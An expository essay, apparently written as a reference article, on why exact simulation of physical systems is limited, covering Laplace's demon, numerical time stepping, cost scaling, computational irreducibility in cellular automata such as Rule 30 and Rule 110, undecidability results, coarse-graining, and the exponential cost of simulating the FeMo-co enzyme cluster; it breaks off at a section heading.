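# The limits of simulating whole physical systems, from molecules to the Earth

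## What exact simulation of a physical system would require

A computer simulation of a physical system starts from a description of the system at one moment and calculates, in short time steps, what the system does next. Engineers simulate the air around a helicopter's blades, astronomers simulate colliding galaxies, and chemists simulate molecules atom by atom. Nearly all of these simulations leave out most of the detail. An exact simulation would leave nothing out and follow the system as it really behaves. The question is whether a computer could do this for a molecule, a living cell or the whole Earth and, if not, what prevents it.

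### Laplace's intelligence

The idea is older than computers. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and could analyse all of this. For such a being, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". Later writers named it Laplace's demon. Astronomy inspired the idea. Halley's comet had returned in 1759 within weeks of the date that Alexis Clairaut had calculated from the pulls of Jupiter and Saturn. Laplace held that a molecule of air obeys laws as strictly as a planet does, and that people merely know less about the molecule. The demon still appears in arguments about AI. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) identifies it as one source of the assumption that a superintelligent machine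 could do practically anything.

Laplace did not expect anyone to reach this state, and the rest of his essay is about probability, the tool for reasoning with partial knowledge. The blog post *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) argues that reasoning with partial knowledge was his real point, and that popular retellings mistake the set-up for the conclusion. The post also breaks the demon's power into laws, data and compute. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) makes the same division more formally: the demon can write down the true rule by which the system changes, determine the system's true starting state, and calculate as fast as it likes. An exact simulation has to meet the same three demands on a real computer with limited steps and memory.

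Physicists largely know the laws that an exact simulation of everyday matter would need. The physics blog post *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood* (2010) makes this claim in its title. Laughlin and Pines (2000), in *The Theory of Everything*, give one equation, the Schrödinger equation for electrons and atomic nuclei, that covers air, water, rocks and people. Its only inputs are the charge and mass of the electron, the charges and masses of the nuclei, and Planck's constant. It omits light, gravity and nuclear reactions, though light is easy to add. However, according to *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024), the theories that work at accessible distances are compatible with infinitely many extra terms at the smallest distances, so nobody can rule out that the deepest laws cannot be stated finitely.

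Those extra terms shrink at larger distances, but even a small error in a law can ruin a forecast. Frigg and colleagues illustrate this with fish in a pond. Let *r* be the fish population as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. A forecaster predicts next week's value as 4*r*(1 − *r*), but the true rule differs by up to 0.005 in any one week. When they ran both rules from the same cluster of 1,024 starting values, the two forecasts still overlapped fairly well after four weeks but were completely different after eight. The pond is a simplified model, and an error of 0.005 is very large by the standards of fundamental physics, so the result is more worrying for approximate laws, such as those of ecology, than for the Schrödinger equation.

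### States and time steps

The state of a system is everything one must specify about it at one moment for the laws of physics to determine what happens next. If the Sun and the Earth are treated as two points that attract each other by Newton's gravity, each has three numbers for its position and three for its velocity, so the state is 12 numbers. The masses never change, so they can count as part of the law. The state must include velocities because an Earth at rest would fall into the Sun, while one at the same position moving sideways at 30 kilometres per second would orbit it.

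A time step advances this state by a short interval. In a simulation of the Earth's orbit, the step could be one day, with the Sun treated as fixed. The Sun's pull accelerates the Earth by about 0.006 metres per second every second, so over a day the Earth's velocity changes by about 510 metres per second towards the Sun. Meanwhile, the Earth moves about 2.6 million kilometres in the direction it was already going. The simulation records the new position and velocity, calculates the pull at the new position, and repeats. A year takes 365 steps. Davis and Marcus, in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning*, describe the same loop in general form, in which a simulator chooses an interval, projects the state forward, records it, and continues until a stopping condition holds.

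This recipe moves the Earth in a straight line for a day, but the Earth's real path curves, so the first step alone leaves it about 22,000 kilometres too far from the Sun. Steps of an hour reduce the error of a single step to about 38 kilometres but require 24 times as many steps. Errors of this kind can accumulate in one direction. Davis and Marcus describe a pendulum that, under the simplest stepping method, swings a little higher each time until it goes over the top. Steps that are too long can also miss an event altogether. If one compact disc is dropped onto another from a metre up, the simulated discs pass straight through each other when the steps are longer than about a third of a millisecond.

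One of the better methods, the leapfrog, updates positions and velocities alternately, half a step apart. The lecture notes *High performance computing and numerical modelling* (2014) show that it can follow an orbit without the large build-up of energy error seen in some more elaborate methods. It also returns to its starting state when run backwards, apart from rounding error.

### Exact solutions, exact simulations and models

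The motion of two bodies can be calculated without stepping, because Newton's equations for them have an exact solution, meaning a formula that gives the motion directly. No closed formula covers the general case of three bodies. Musielak and Quarles (2015) explain in *The three-body problem* that three bodies need 18 equations for their 18 numbers. Conserved quantities such as energy and momentum, together with two further reductions, cut the 18 to six, but no further. Karl Sundman found a complete solution in 1912 in the form of an infinite series, but the series converges too slowly to be usable. Stepping can therefore be more useful in practice than an exact solution. The American Mathematical Society's *Celestial Mechanics on a Graphing Calculator* points out that people use stepping to predict the paths of spacecraft.

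An exact simulation tracks a system's full state under the full physical laws and keeps the error within a bound chosen in advance. Some error is allowed because a computer holds only finitely many digits. For example, to predict the Earth's position next year to within a kilometre, one would shorten the time step and carry more digits until the error stayed under a kilometre.

A model leaves out part of the state or part of the laws, so it can answer only some questions. The calculation above is a model that treats the Earth as a point, so it can give the date on which the Earth is nearest to the Sun but can't predict ocean tides. Ceperley (1999), in *Microscopic simulations in physics*, distinguishes two kinds of work along these lines. In one, the physicist takes the equations as given and tries to work out their consequences without uncontrolled approximations. In the other, the modeller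 invents rules that are easy to compute and may ask only later whether any real system follows them.

Some questions can be answered without simulation. Davis and Marcus imagine a locked suitcase that an airline loses on the way to Chicago. Three days later it turns up in Dallas, battered but still locked. Nobody could simulate its journey, because nobody knows what happened to it, but the shirt its owner packed is certainly still inside.

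### How the cost grows

Whether an exact simulation is feasible depends above all on how the computational work grows with the number of particles, *n*. If each atom interacts only with its near neighbours, the work grows linearly, so doubling the number of atoms doubles the work. If every body pulls on every other, a direct calculation has to include every pair, and the work grows as *n*². This is an example of polynomial growth, in which *n* is raised to a fixed power. If that power is three, doubling the number of particles multiplies the work by eight. In exponential growth, each added particle multiplies the work by a fixed factor. If that factor is two, the work grows as 2ⁿ.

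The table converts these rates to running times on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer that ranked first on the TOP500 list in November 2026 with 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

| Particles (*n*) | *n* operations | *n*³ operations | 2ⁿ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | under a microsecond | under a microsecond | half a millisecond |
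| 100 | under a microsecond | under a microsecond | 18,000 years |
| 150 | under a microsecond | under a microsecond | 2 × 10¹⁹ years |
| 1 million | under a microsecond | half a second | a number of years with about 301,000 digits |
| 1 billion | under a microsecond | 14 years | a number of years with about 301 million digits |

A machine a thousand times faster could simulate a thousand times as many particles in the linear case, ten times as many in the cubic case, and just ten additional particles in the exponential case.

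Even when the amount of computation grows only linearly with the number of atoms, a computer can simulate only a tiny block of matter. Ceperley estimated the largest block that the fastest computer of 1999 could simulate in a year of running time, assuming about 100 operations per atom per step and enough steps for sound to cross the block. This was a cube of silicon about two micrometres on a side. LineShine performs roughly seven million times as many operations in a year, but on the same assumptions the edge of the cube grows only about fiftyfold, to a tenth of a millimetre, because a longer edge means more atoms in all three directions and more time steps. The positions and velocities of those atoms would fill more than six exabytes (6 × 10¹⁸ bytes) of memory.

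These figures are for atoms treated as small balls with simple forces between them. The real forces come from electrons, which obey quantum mechanics. The state of a quantum system is a wave function, a list with one number for every possible arrangement of all the particles. Ceperley notes that if one particle needs *b* numbers, *N* particles need about *b*ᴺ, whereas Laplace's classical particles needed only 6*N*. On a coarse grid with ten points along each axis, *b* is 1,000, so ten electrons need 10³⁰ numbers, while ten classical particles need 60. The field's history reflects this difference. Between the 1950s and 1999, classical simulations grew from 224 hard spheres to hundreds of millions of atoms, while the most accurate calculations of quantum collisions went from two particles to four. A wave function also gives only the probabilities of what a measurement will find, so even a perfect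 quantum simulation could not predict the future with the certainty Laplace expected.

### Worst cases, intractable problems and undecidable ones

Laughlin and Pines are right that storing the whole wave function takes computing resources that grow exponentially with the number of particles. But they also conclude that no computer will ever accurately solve the equation of everyday matter for more than about ten particles, which is too strong as a claim about every system and every question. Computer scientists distinguish worst-case difficulty, which is how hard the hardest instance of a given size is to solve, from typical difficulty, which is how hard the instances people actually meet are, and the two can differ greatly.

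Ceperley had listed exceptions a year earlier. Physicists could compute the equilibrium properties of thousands of helium atoms, including the onset of superfluidity, by essentially exact methods. These methods work because helium-4 atoms are bosons, particles whose contributions to the sum all have the same sign. Electrons are fermions, whose contributions largely cancel, so the computing time for a given accuracy generally grows exponentially. Even for bosons, the methods avoid the barrier by computing averages at a fixed temperature rather than the full state, and they do not follow the atoms' motion.

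A problem is intractable if it can be solved in principle, but the computation required grows too fast with the size of the problem to be practical. It is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case, however long the algorithm runs. The standard example is Alan Turing's halting problem of 1936, which is to determine whether any given computer program will ever stop. By contrast, a program's state after a million steps is decidable, because one can run the million steps and look. A faster computer can solve more cases of an intractable problem, but it cannot make an undecidable problem decidable, although many individual cases of an undecidable problem may still be easy. For some physical questions, nobody knows whether they are decidable. Davis and Marcus mention the example of finding the exact time of the next collision between rotating rigid objects.

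### Four obstacles

Arguments against Laplace's demon include chaos, quantum randomness and computational complexity, all mentioned in the computer-science blog post *laplaces demon* (2014). For actual simulations, it helps to separate four obstacles.

Simulating a system exactly requires enough memory to hold its state and enough computation to update it. If the system is computationally irreducible, Stephen Wolfram's term, no method can reach a later state in far fewer steps than the system itself takes, so the quickest way to learn the outcome is to run every step. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so an error in the tenth decimal place eventually ruins a forecast. The last obstacle is ignorance of the starting state, since nobody has measured, for example, the position of every molecule in a living bacterium.

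Each of these can occur without the others. The fish rule 4*r*(1 − *r*) is chaotic, yet its state is a single number and it has a shortcut. If the starting value is sin²θ, the value after *t* weeks is sin²(2ᵗθ). This formula gives the value for any week directly, but any error in θ still doubles every week. The wave function of a hundred electrons is far too large to store, yet small errors in it do not grow, because the Schrödinger equation keeps the distance between two wave functions constant. A program that scrambles a short number a billion times has a tiny state, a known start and no rounding error, but if the scrambling rule is well designed, the only known way to get the result is to run all billion rounds. An undiscovered comet may follow a simple orbit, but astronomers can't calculate it because nobody has observed the comet.

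The scrambling program also shows that exact simulation is possible without a shortcut, but it requires computing every step.

For any real system, we can ask whether anybody could simulate it exactly and, if not, which obstacle prevents it. We can also ask how much that matters to someone who wants to predict the system or to design something that works. Design often starts before there is anything to simulate. In an example from Davis and Marcus, a person planning a terrarium for a pet toad can tell at once that it needs air, a flat bottom and a top that the toad cannot jump out of.

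## Cellular automata and computational irreducibility

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all update their colour together, in discrete steps, according to one fixed rule. John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam introduced the idea in the 1940s. Cellular automata are useful for studying shortcuts because the other three obstacles to exact simulation hardly matter for them. A computer can store the state, the experimenter chooses the starting state, and cells that are either black or white produce no rounding errors.

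The simplest cellular automata, called elementary, consist of a single row of black (1) and white (0) cells. A cell's next colour depends on its current colour and the colours of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns a new colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram ran all of them on a computer in 1981. He numbered each rule by reading its eight new colours as a binary number (Zwirn, 2023, *Explaining Emergence*). Rule 90, for example, has the new colours 01011010, which is 90 in binary.

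| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### Rule 90 has a shortcut

Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Starting from a single black cell, and writing 1 for black and 0 for white, the first rows are 1, 101, 10001 and 1010101. This is Pascal's triangle of binomial coefficients, with a black cell for each odd number and a white cell for each even one. The pattern widens by two cells at every step, so running the rule for *t* steps takes about *t*² cell updates, or a trillion updates for a million steps.

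Rule 90 can be computed much faster by skipping steps. After two steps, a cell is black if exactly one of the cells two places to its left and right was black, because the cell's own old colour enters the calculation twice and cancels out. The same holds at four places after four steps, at eight places after eight steps, and so on for every power of two. A million is the sum of seven powers of two (524,288 + 262,144 + 131,072 + 65,536 + 16,384 + 512 + 64), so seven jumps replace a million steps. Each jump doubles the number of black cells, so starting from one black cell, row 1,000,000 contains just 128 of them among 2,000,001 cells.

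A cell's colour depends on its distance from the left edge of the pattern. If the distance is odd, the cell is white. If it is even, the cell is black exactly when every 1 in the binary form of half the distance lines up with a 1 in the binary form of *t*. For *t* = 1,000,000, which is 11110100001001000000 in binary, this means comparing 20 digits instead of performing a trillion updates. The cell 128 places from the edge is black, because half of 128 is 64 and the 64s digit of *t* is 1. The cell six places from the edge is white, because half of six is three, which is 11 in binary, and *t* ends in zeros.

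### Rule 30 and the prize questions

Under Rule 30, a cell takes the colour of its left neighbour if the cell itself and its right neighbour are both white, and the opposite colour otherwise. Starting from one black cell, and writing 1 for black and 0 for white, the rows are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111, 110010001. The left side of the pattern settles into stripes, but most of the rest looks random, and nobody has found a way to work out a distant row without computing the rows before it.

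Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, traces the difficulty of predicting Rule 30 to one term in its formula. If *p*, *q* and *r* are the three cells above, the new colour is the remainder when *p* + *q* + *r* + *qr* is divided by 2. Without the product *qr*, the formula would give Rule 150, which has shortcuts like those of Rule 90. In the column beside the centre of Rule 150's pattern, the colour in row *n* depends only on whether the binary form of *n* ends in an even or odd number of zeros. With the product included, the formula for several steps at once grows with the number of steps and shows no sign of simplifying.

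In the same post, Wolfram offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about the centre column of Rule 30's pattern. Does the column ever start to repeat? Do black and white cells occur equally often in the long run? Does finding the *n*th cell always take at least about *n* operations? Running the rule takes about *n*² operations, so a yes to the last question would still allow a moderate speed-up but rule out a dramatic one. In the first billion steps the column didn't repeat, and it contained 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones.

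None of the three prize questions has an accepted answer. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. Her proof uses the fact that a cell's left neighbour can be worked out from the cell, its right neighbour and the cell below it, so two adjacent periodic columns would make every column to their left periodic too. This doesn't settle the prize question, which is about a single column. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that no single column ever settles permanently on one colour. For example, the centre column could stay white forever only if there were infinitely many black cells to its left, which a pattern that grows from one cell never has. No one has yet ruled out a column that eventually alternates between black and white.

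On the second question, *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) gives a short proof that each cell is black with probability exactly one half, but only if the starting row is random. On the third, which concerns irreducibility, *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) excludes some very simple shortcuts. A machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the binary digits of *n*, last digit first, and outputs the *n*th cell would need at least 8,191 states, while four are enough for the Rule 150 column. *Rule 30 Resolved* (2026), an upload from March, announced a "structural resolution", but Condrey still treated the first question as open in September. In October, *Rule 30*, a page from the amateur research project Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, listed all three questions as open.

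The third question may stay open for a long time even if Wolfram's expected answer is correct. Proving him right would require showing that no program is fast, including programs nobody has thought of. Wolfram notes that almost all known results of this kind are weak: they show only that a program needs about log *n* steps to read the digits of *n*. For the millionth cell, that is about 20 steps, while running the rule takes roughly a trillion.

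### What Wolfram claims

Wolfram developed the idea of computational irreducibility in papers of 1984 and 1985 and in his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002). He conjectures that Rule 30 is typical, and that many natural systems have no shortcut either. He bases this on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost every process whose behaviour is not obviously simple carries out equally sophisticated computations. Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* argues that a scientist or an AI trying to predict a natural system is also performing a computation, which is no more sophisticated than the system's own and so cannot systematically jump ahead of it.

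Theorems show that some elementary automata can carry out any computation and that some computations have no large shortcut. On shortcuts, *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) cites the time hierarchy theorem, which implies that some problems a computer can solve in about *n*² log² *n* steps cannot be solved by any program in *n*² steps. The other claims are conjectures, including the irreducibility of Rule 30 and of any particular natural system, and the Principle of Computational Equivalence.

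The inference from equal sophistication to equal speed is also weak. Two computers can be capable of the same computations while one takes a thousand times as many steps. Even if the principle is true, a supercomputer could be only as sophisticated as a storm, in Wolfram's sense, and still reach the answer first by a more efficient route.

Past failures to find a shortcut are not strong evidence either. Until 1995, mathematicians assumed that nobody could compute the *n*th digit of π without computing all the earlier ones. Simon Plouffe then found a way to do this for binary digits, although Wolfram points out that his method still takes at least about *n* operations.

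### A definition that works

Zwirn and Delahaye show that the usual informal definition of irreducibility fails. Under that definition, a system is irreducible if the only way to learn its state after *n* steps is to go through all the earlier states. A program could run Rule 30 with black and white swapped throughout, then swap them back at the end. This would save no work, but the program wouldn't pass through any of the earlier rows of Rule 30, so Rule 30 would count as reducible under the informal definition.

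Defining irreducibility by speed alone runs into a different problem. A table with 32 entries can give a cell's colour from the five cells two rows above it, which halves the number of steps. Larger tables can reduce it by a factor of three, ten or a thousand. By the linear speed-up theorem, roughly speaking, a redesigned computer can speed up any long computation by any constant factor. If a system were irreducible only when no program took fewer steps, nothing would be irreducible. Any single case also has a trivial shortcut, because once somebody knows the millionth row, a program can print it. A sensible definition therefore has to concern methods that work for every *n* and ignore constant factors.

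Zwirn and Delahaye define irreducibility using Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in which a head reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Suppose a program computes row *n* for every *n*. The program follows the automaton if it produces an intermediate result for each earlier row, in order, and if one fixed procedure can quickly turn each result into the corresponding row. "Quickly" means within some fixed multiple of the average time per row. The automaton is irreducible if every such program follows it, so no program can be faster than a full step-by-step simulation by more than a constant factor.

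This is Zwirn's looser 2023 form. The 2011 version required the conversion to take a negligible fraction of the average time per row. That is too strict for the colour-swapped program, because changing back the 2*n* + 1 cells of a row takes about as long as computing a row.

The definition is precise, but nobody has proved that any function satisfies it. The candidates that Zwirn and Delahaye list include Rule 30, Rule 110, the decimal digits of 2ⁿ, the factorial *n*! and the *n*th prime. The last three do not satisfy the definition. Repeated squaring reaches 2ⁿ without computing most of the smaller powers, and Zwirn (2013) makes the same point about 3ⁿ in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*. A computer can find a large factorial much faster by multiplying the numbers in balanced groups than by listing every smaller factorial. Since the 1980s, mathematicians have been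 able to find the *n*th prime in roughly *n*^(2/3) steps without listing the primes before it. These failures leave the automata as better candidates, but they also show that a process can easily look irreducible when it is not.

### Gorard's slowdown theorem

The mathematician Jonathan Gorard takes a different approach in *The Slowdown Theorem* (2018), which considers a physical experiment controlled by a computer. A cannon fires a particle at a sharp wedge, and the particle bounces up into one detector or down into another. The computer's output sets the height of the cannon, which determines which detector the particle hits.

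Suppose a program could forecast the result of every such experiment in fewer steps than the experiment takes. The computer controlling the cannon could then run that program to forecast its own experiment. If the forecast is "up", the computer aims the cannon to send the particle down, and if the forecast is "down", it aims the cannon to send the particle up. The forecast is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist. Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable uses the same trick.

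Gorard concludes that at least one experiment of this kind is irreducible, but the argument shows only that for every forecasting program there is an experiment that defeats it. A different program might forecast that experiment easily. Gorard also defines irreducibility by the number of steps on one fixed input, and for any one input there is always a program that prints the right answer. Two papers from the same year seem to contradict each other because they define irreducibility differently. Gorard (2023), in *A Functorial Perspective on (Multi)computational Irreducibility*, writes that it is easy to prove that any Turing-complete computation is irreducible, while Zwirn writes that the existence of irreducible functions is an open problem. Zwirn's definition comes closer to what a forecaster would want to know.

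The theorem also assumes a closed, deterministic system with discrete states. Gorard says that it does not apply to quantum systems, for which physicists have separate theorems about how far a simulation can be sped up. More importantly, the experiment contains a computer programmed to contradict the forecast. A protein or a hurricane contains no such computer, so the theorem does not establish whether either has a shortcut.

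### Rule 110 and parallel computers

Rule 110 is the simplest automaton known to be universal, meaning that with the right starting row it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. Under this rule, a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1 (Cook, 2009, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*).

*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) sets out the two parts of Matthew Cook's proof. The first concerns a simple kind of program called a cyclic tag system, which has a string of binary digits and a fixed list of strings that it uses in rotation, one per step. At each step, the system deletes the first digit of the binary string. If that digit was 1, it adds that step's item from the list to the end. With the list 11, 0 and the starting string 1, the string becomes 11, then 10, then 011, then 11 again. Cook showed that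 some cyclic tag systems can imitate a universal Turing machine.

In the second part, Cook showed that Rule 110 can simulate those cyclic tag systems. Its patterns contain gliders, small structures that repeat as they move across the row at a constant speed. He found starting rows in which gliders represent the digits and collisions between them carry out the deletions and additions. Each starting row has a repeating pattern on the left, another on the right, and the data in the middle.

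Because Rule 110 is universal, some questions about it are undecidable. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) gives the example of whether a particular type of glider will ever appear from a given middle section. Like the halting problem, this question sets no limit on the number of steps.

Cook's original construction was very slow, and researchers assumed that Rule 110 needed exponentially many steps to imitate a Turing machine. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods later showed that a polynomial number is enough. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) reports that this result proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and a problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be efficiently translated into it.

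P-completeness mainly concerns parallel computers. With one processor per cell, a computer can update a whole row at once, so *t* steps take *t* rounds instead of about *t*² separate updates. It still has to finish each row before starting the next. If many processors could reduce the *t* rounds to about (log *t*)², they could do the same for every problem in P. Most computer scientists think this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

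*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) goes further and says that predicting Rule 110 requires simulating every step in sequence. This does not follow from P-completeness, because a P-complete problem can still have a shortcut that takes far fewer steps. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality* describes an automaton designed to simulate a Turing machine slowly, taking, for example, *n*³ steps to reproduce *n* steps of the machine. Predicting this automaton is still P-complete, but when the starting row encodes the machine, running the machine directly replaces a million steps with 100. P-completeness also describes the hardest starting rows, and others may be easy to predict.

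### Undecidable questions in physics

Physical systems can also act as universal computers, at least in idealised form. In 1990 Cristopher Moore described a single particle moving under fixed forces in three dimensions whose path imitates a Turing machine. The digits of the particle's position represent the symbols on the tape. Even given the exact starting position, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the particle will ever enter a given region. This goes beyond chaos, where prediction fails because the starting position is not known exactly.

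Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved a similar result in 2015 about whether a quantum material has a spectral gap, a minimum amount of energy needed to lift it out of its lowest-energy state. They constructed interactions between particles on an infinite two-dimensional grid for which the existence of a gap depends on whether a given Turing machine halts. In 2021 Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas constructed a steady flow of an ideal fluid, one without viscosity, in which the path of a drifting particle simulates a universal Turing machine. Whether such a particle ever reaches a given region is therefore undecidable. Gorard conjectures that it is also undecidable whether a body will ever escape from a group of bodies that attract one another by gravity.

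These constructions have little bearing on ordinary matter, because each relies on something infinite. Moore's particle needs a position with unlimited digits, but in a box one metre wide, a position known to within the width of an atom has only about 33 binary digits, enough for a tape of 33 cells. The quantum result needs an infinitely large grid, and the fluid has to be perfectly smooth at every scale, whereas a real fluid is made of molecules.

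If Rule 30 runs on a ring of *n* cells instead of an endless row, it has only 2ⁿ possible states, so it must eventually repeat, and an algorithm can answer any question about its future. But on the small rings that Wolfram tested, the period grew roughly as 2^(0.63*n*). At that rate, a ring of 500 cells would take about 10⁹⁵ steps to repeat, so its long-run behaviour is decidable but intractable. Undecidability does not prevent exact simulation of a real piece of matter over a limited time, but it does rule out a general method for answering every question about every possible arrangement of matter, since people can build computers out of matter.

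### Predicting less than everything

Most people who want a prediction do not need every detail. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld tested whether complicated automata could become predictable if the details were given up. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) describes their method, an exact form of coarse-graining. They divided the row of cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single new cell according to a fixed table, and looked for a rule for the new cells. The new rule counts as correct only if running the original rule and then coarse-graining the result always gives the same outcome as coarse-graining the start and then running the new rule.

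Rule 146 looks disordered from a random start, but part of its behaviour can be predicted at a coarser scale. A cell becomes black only if the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 001, where 1 is black. The coarse version divides the row into blocks of three cells and counts a block as black only if all three are black. Three black cells in a row can only come from five black cells in a row one step earlier, so after three steps a block is black only if that block and both its neighbours were black at the start. This is Rule 128, one of the simplest rules. Every black region loses one block from each side at each coarse step (three original steps), so its initial width determines when it will vanish. The details inside the white blocks remain as complicated as before.

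Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings of this kind for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. In the first of their two papers, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), they reported that these included rules from all four of Wolfram's classes, which range from automata that quickly become uniform to ones with gliders. At least one was universal. They concluded that a physical system can be irreducible in detail and still be predictable at the level that people care about.

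How much coarse-graining helps depends on what the coarse description keeps. For example, no row of cells produces the pattern 01010 under Rule 110, so that pattern can appear only in the starting row. If we divide the row into blocks of five cells and call a block black when it reads 01010 and white otherwise, every block is white from the first coarse step onward. This correctly predicts the coarse behavior of a universal automaton for all time, but it doesn't help anyone find the result of the computation. Israeli and Goldenfeld found no coarse-graining for 16 rules, including Rule 30, which, Zwirn writes, seems impossible to coarse-grain.

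Wolfram has also tested whether a neural network can find shortcuts. He trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton running on rows 64 cells wide. The network received the top half of each example and predicted the bottom half. It was usually right where the pattern was simple. Where the pattern was complicated, its predictions were often roughly right but wrong in the details, and one early mistake tended to make everything after it wrong. More training helped, but the improvement had largely levelled off by the end.

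We would expect this result if the complicated parts were irreducible, but it is weak evidence that they are. The network was small, and the 32 million examples covered only about one in 600 billion possible starting rows. Another network might find a regularity that this one missed, and Wolfram notes that the training curve had sudden drops and might have had more to come. The experiment also tested only prediction by a shortcut. An AI that worked out the rule and ran it step by step would get every cell right, but it would need as much computation as the full simulation.

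Wolfram argues that science remains possible despite irreducibility because every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, aspects of its behaviour that one can predict with little effort. He says science has mostly concentrated on these. The claim about infinitely many pockets is easy to satisfy in a literal sense. Under Rule 110, for example, the pattern 01010 cannot appear after the start, so neither can any longer pattern that contains it, which already gives infinitely many correct predictions. It is harder to determine whether the pockets include the things one wants to know.

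Rowland (2006), in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*, proved that part of Rule 30's pattern has a regular nested structure. The pattern is also regular along its right edge. The edge cell is always black, so the rule makes the cell just inside it change colour at every step. That cell is black in odd-numbered rows and white in even-numbered ones, so it is white in row 1,000,000. Every diagonal parallel to this edge also repeats, with a period that is a power of two. But the periods get longer further in, and the 54th diagonal repeats only after 4,194,304 rows. The centre cell of row 1,000,000 is about a million diagonals from the edge, where this regularity does not help predict its colour.

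## An enzyme's metal cluster and the cost of quantum chemistry

Nitrogenase is an enzyme that certain bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, a form of nitrogen that plants can absorb. The reaction happens at a cluster of 18 atoms, seven of them iron and one molybdenum, called the iron-molybdenum cofactor or FeMo-co. From 2017 onward, researchers in quantum computing used FeMo-co as their standard example of a molecule that ordinary computers could not simulate. In 2026, chemists estimated the energy of the standard model of FeMo-co on ordinary computers.

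Physicists know the laws that govern the cluster, and experiments have located its atoms. The main obstacle to simulating it exactly is the size of its quantum state, which grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Computational irreducibility matters only when simulating how the electrons move over time.

### Counting the arrangements

An orbital is a pattern in space that an electron can occupy. Each orbital can hold two electrons, one with its spin (a magnetic property) pointing up and the other with it pointing down. Chemists choose a finite set of orbitals and consider every way of distributing the electrons among them. The wave function contains one number for each arrangement.

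Ten spin-up electrons can occupy 20 orbitals in 184,756 ways, and so can ten spin-down electrons, which makes about 34 billion combined arrangements. Doubling the size of the molecule, to 40 electrons in 40 orbitals, roughly squares that number, to 1.9 × 10²².

The model of FeMo-co that most researchers now use has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals. Experiments show that the cluster has the net spin of three unpaired electrons, so 58 electrons have spin up and 55 have spin down. There are 1.25 × 10¹⁷ ways to place 58 electrons in 76 orbitals and 2.91 × 10¹⁸ ways to place 55, which multiply to 3.64 × 10³⁵ arrangements. At eight bytes per arrangement, the wave function would fill about 3 × 10³⁶ bytes. The model leaves out some of the real cluster's orbitals, so the full wave function is even larger.

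The largest exact calculation of this kind so far is for a single magnesium atom. In *Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction*, Shayit, Liao and colleagues (2025) placed its 12 electrons in 100 orbitals that hold one electron each, which gives 1.05 × 10¹⁵ arrangements. The calculation took 8.6 hours on 1,500 nodes of the supercomputer Perlmutter. It used seven lists of numbers, each as long as the wave function, which would normally fill 112 petabytes. The program needed only 457 terabytes because it skipped groups of arrangements that contributed nothing. The FeMo-co model has 3.5 × 10²⁰ times as many arrangements as the magnesium atom.

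| System | Electrons | Orbitals | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster with two iron atoms | 30 | 20 | 2.4 × 10⁸ |
| Propane, with the smallest usual set of orbitals | 26 | 23 | 1.3 × 10¹² |
| Magnesium atom | 12 | 100 (one electron each) | 1.05 × 10¹⁵ |
| Cluster with four iron atoms | 54 | 36 | 8.9 × 10¹⁵ |
| FeMo-co | 113 | 76 | 3.6 × 10³⁵ |
| Ruthenium catalyst | 100 | 100 | 1.0 × 10⁵⁸ |

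These numbers overstate the difficulty of many molecules, because most arrangements contribute very little. Propane held the record before magnesium, and *Go Green* (Loos, Damour and colleagues, 2024) showed that a program could reach nearly the same energy by selecting the small fraction of arrangements that contribute significantly. The ruthenium catalyst in the last row has far more arrangements than FeMo-co, yet *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry* (Koh, Gratsea and colleagues, 2026) estimated its energy from about ten million of them. The calculation took as much computing as a single processor core does in 30 days.

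### What the approximations leave out

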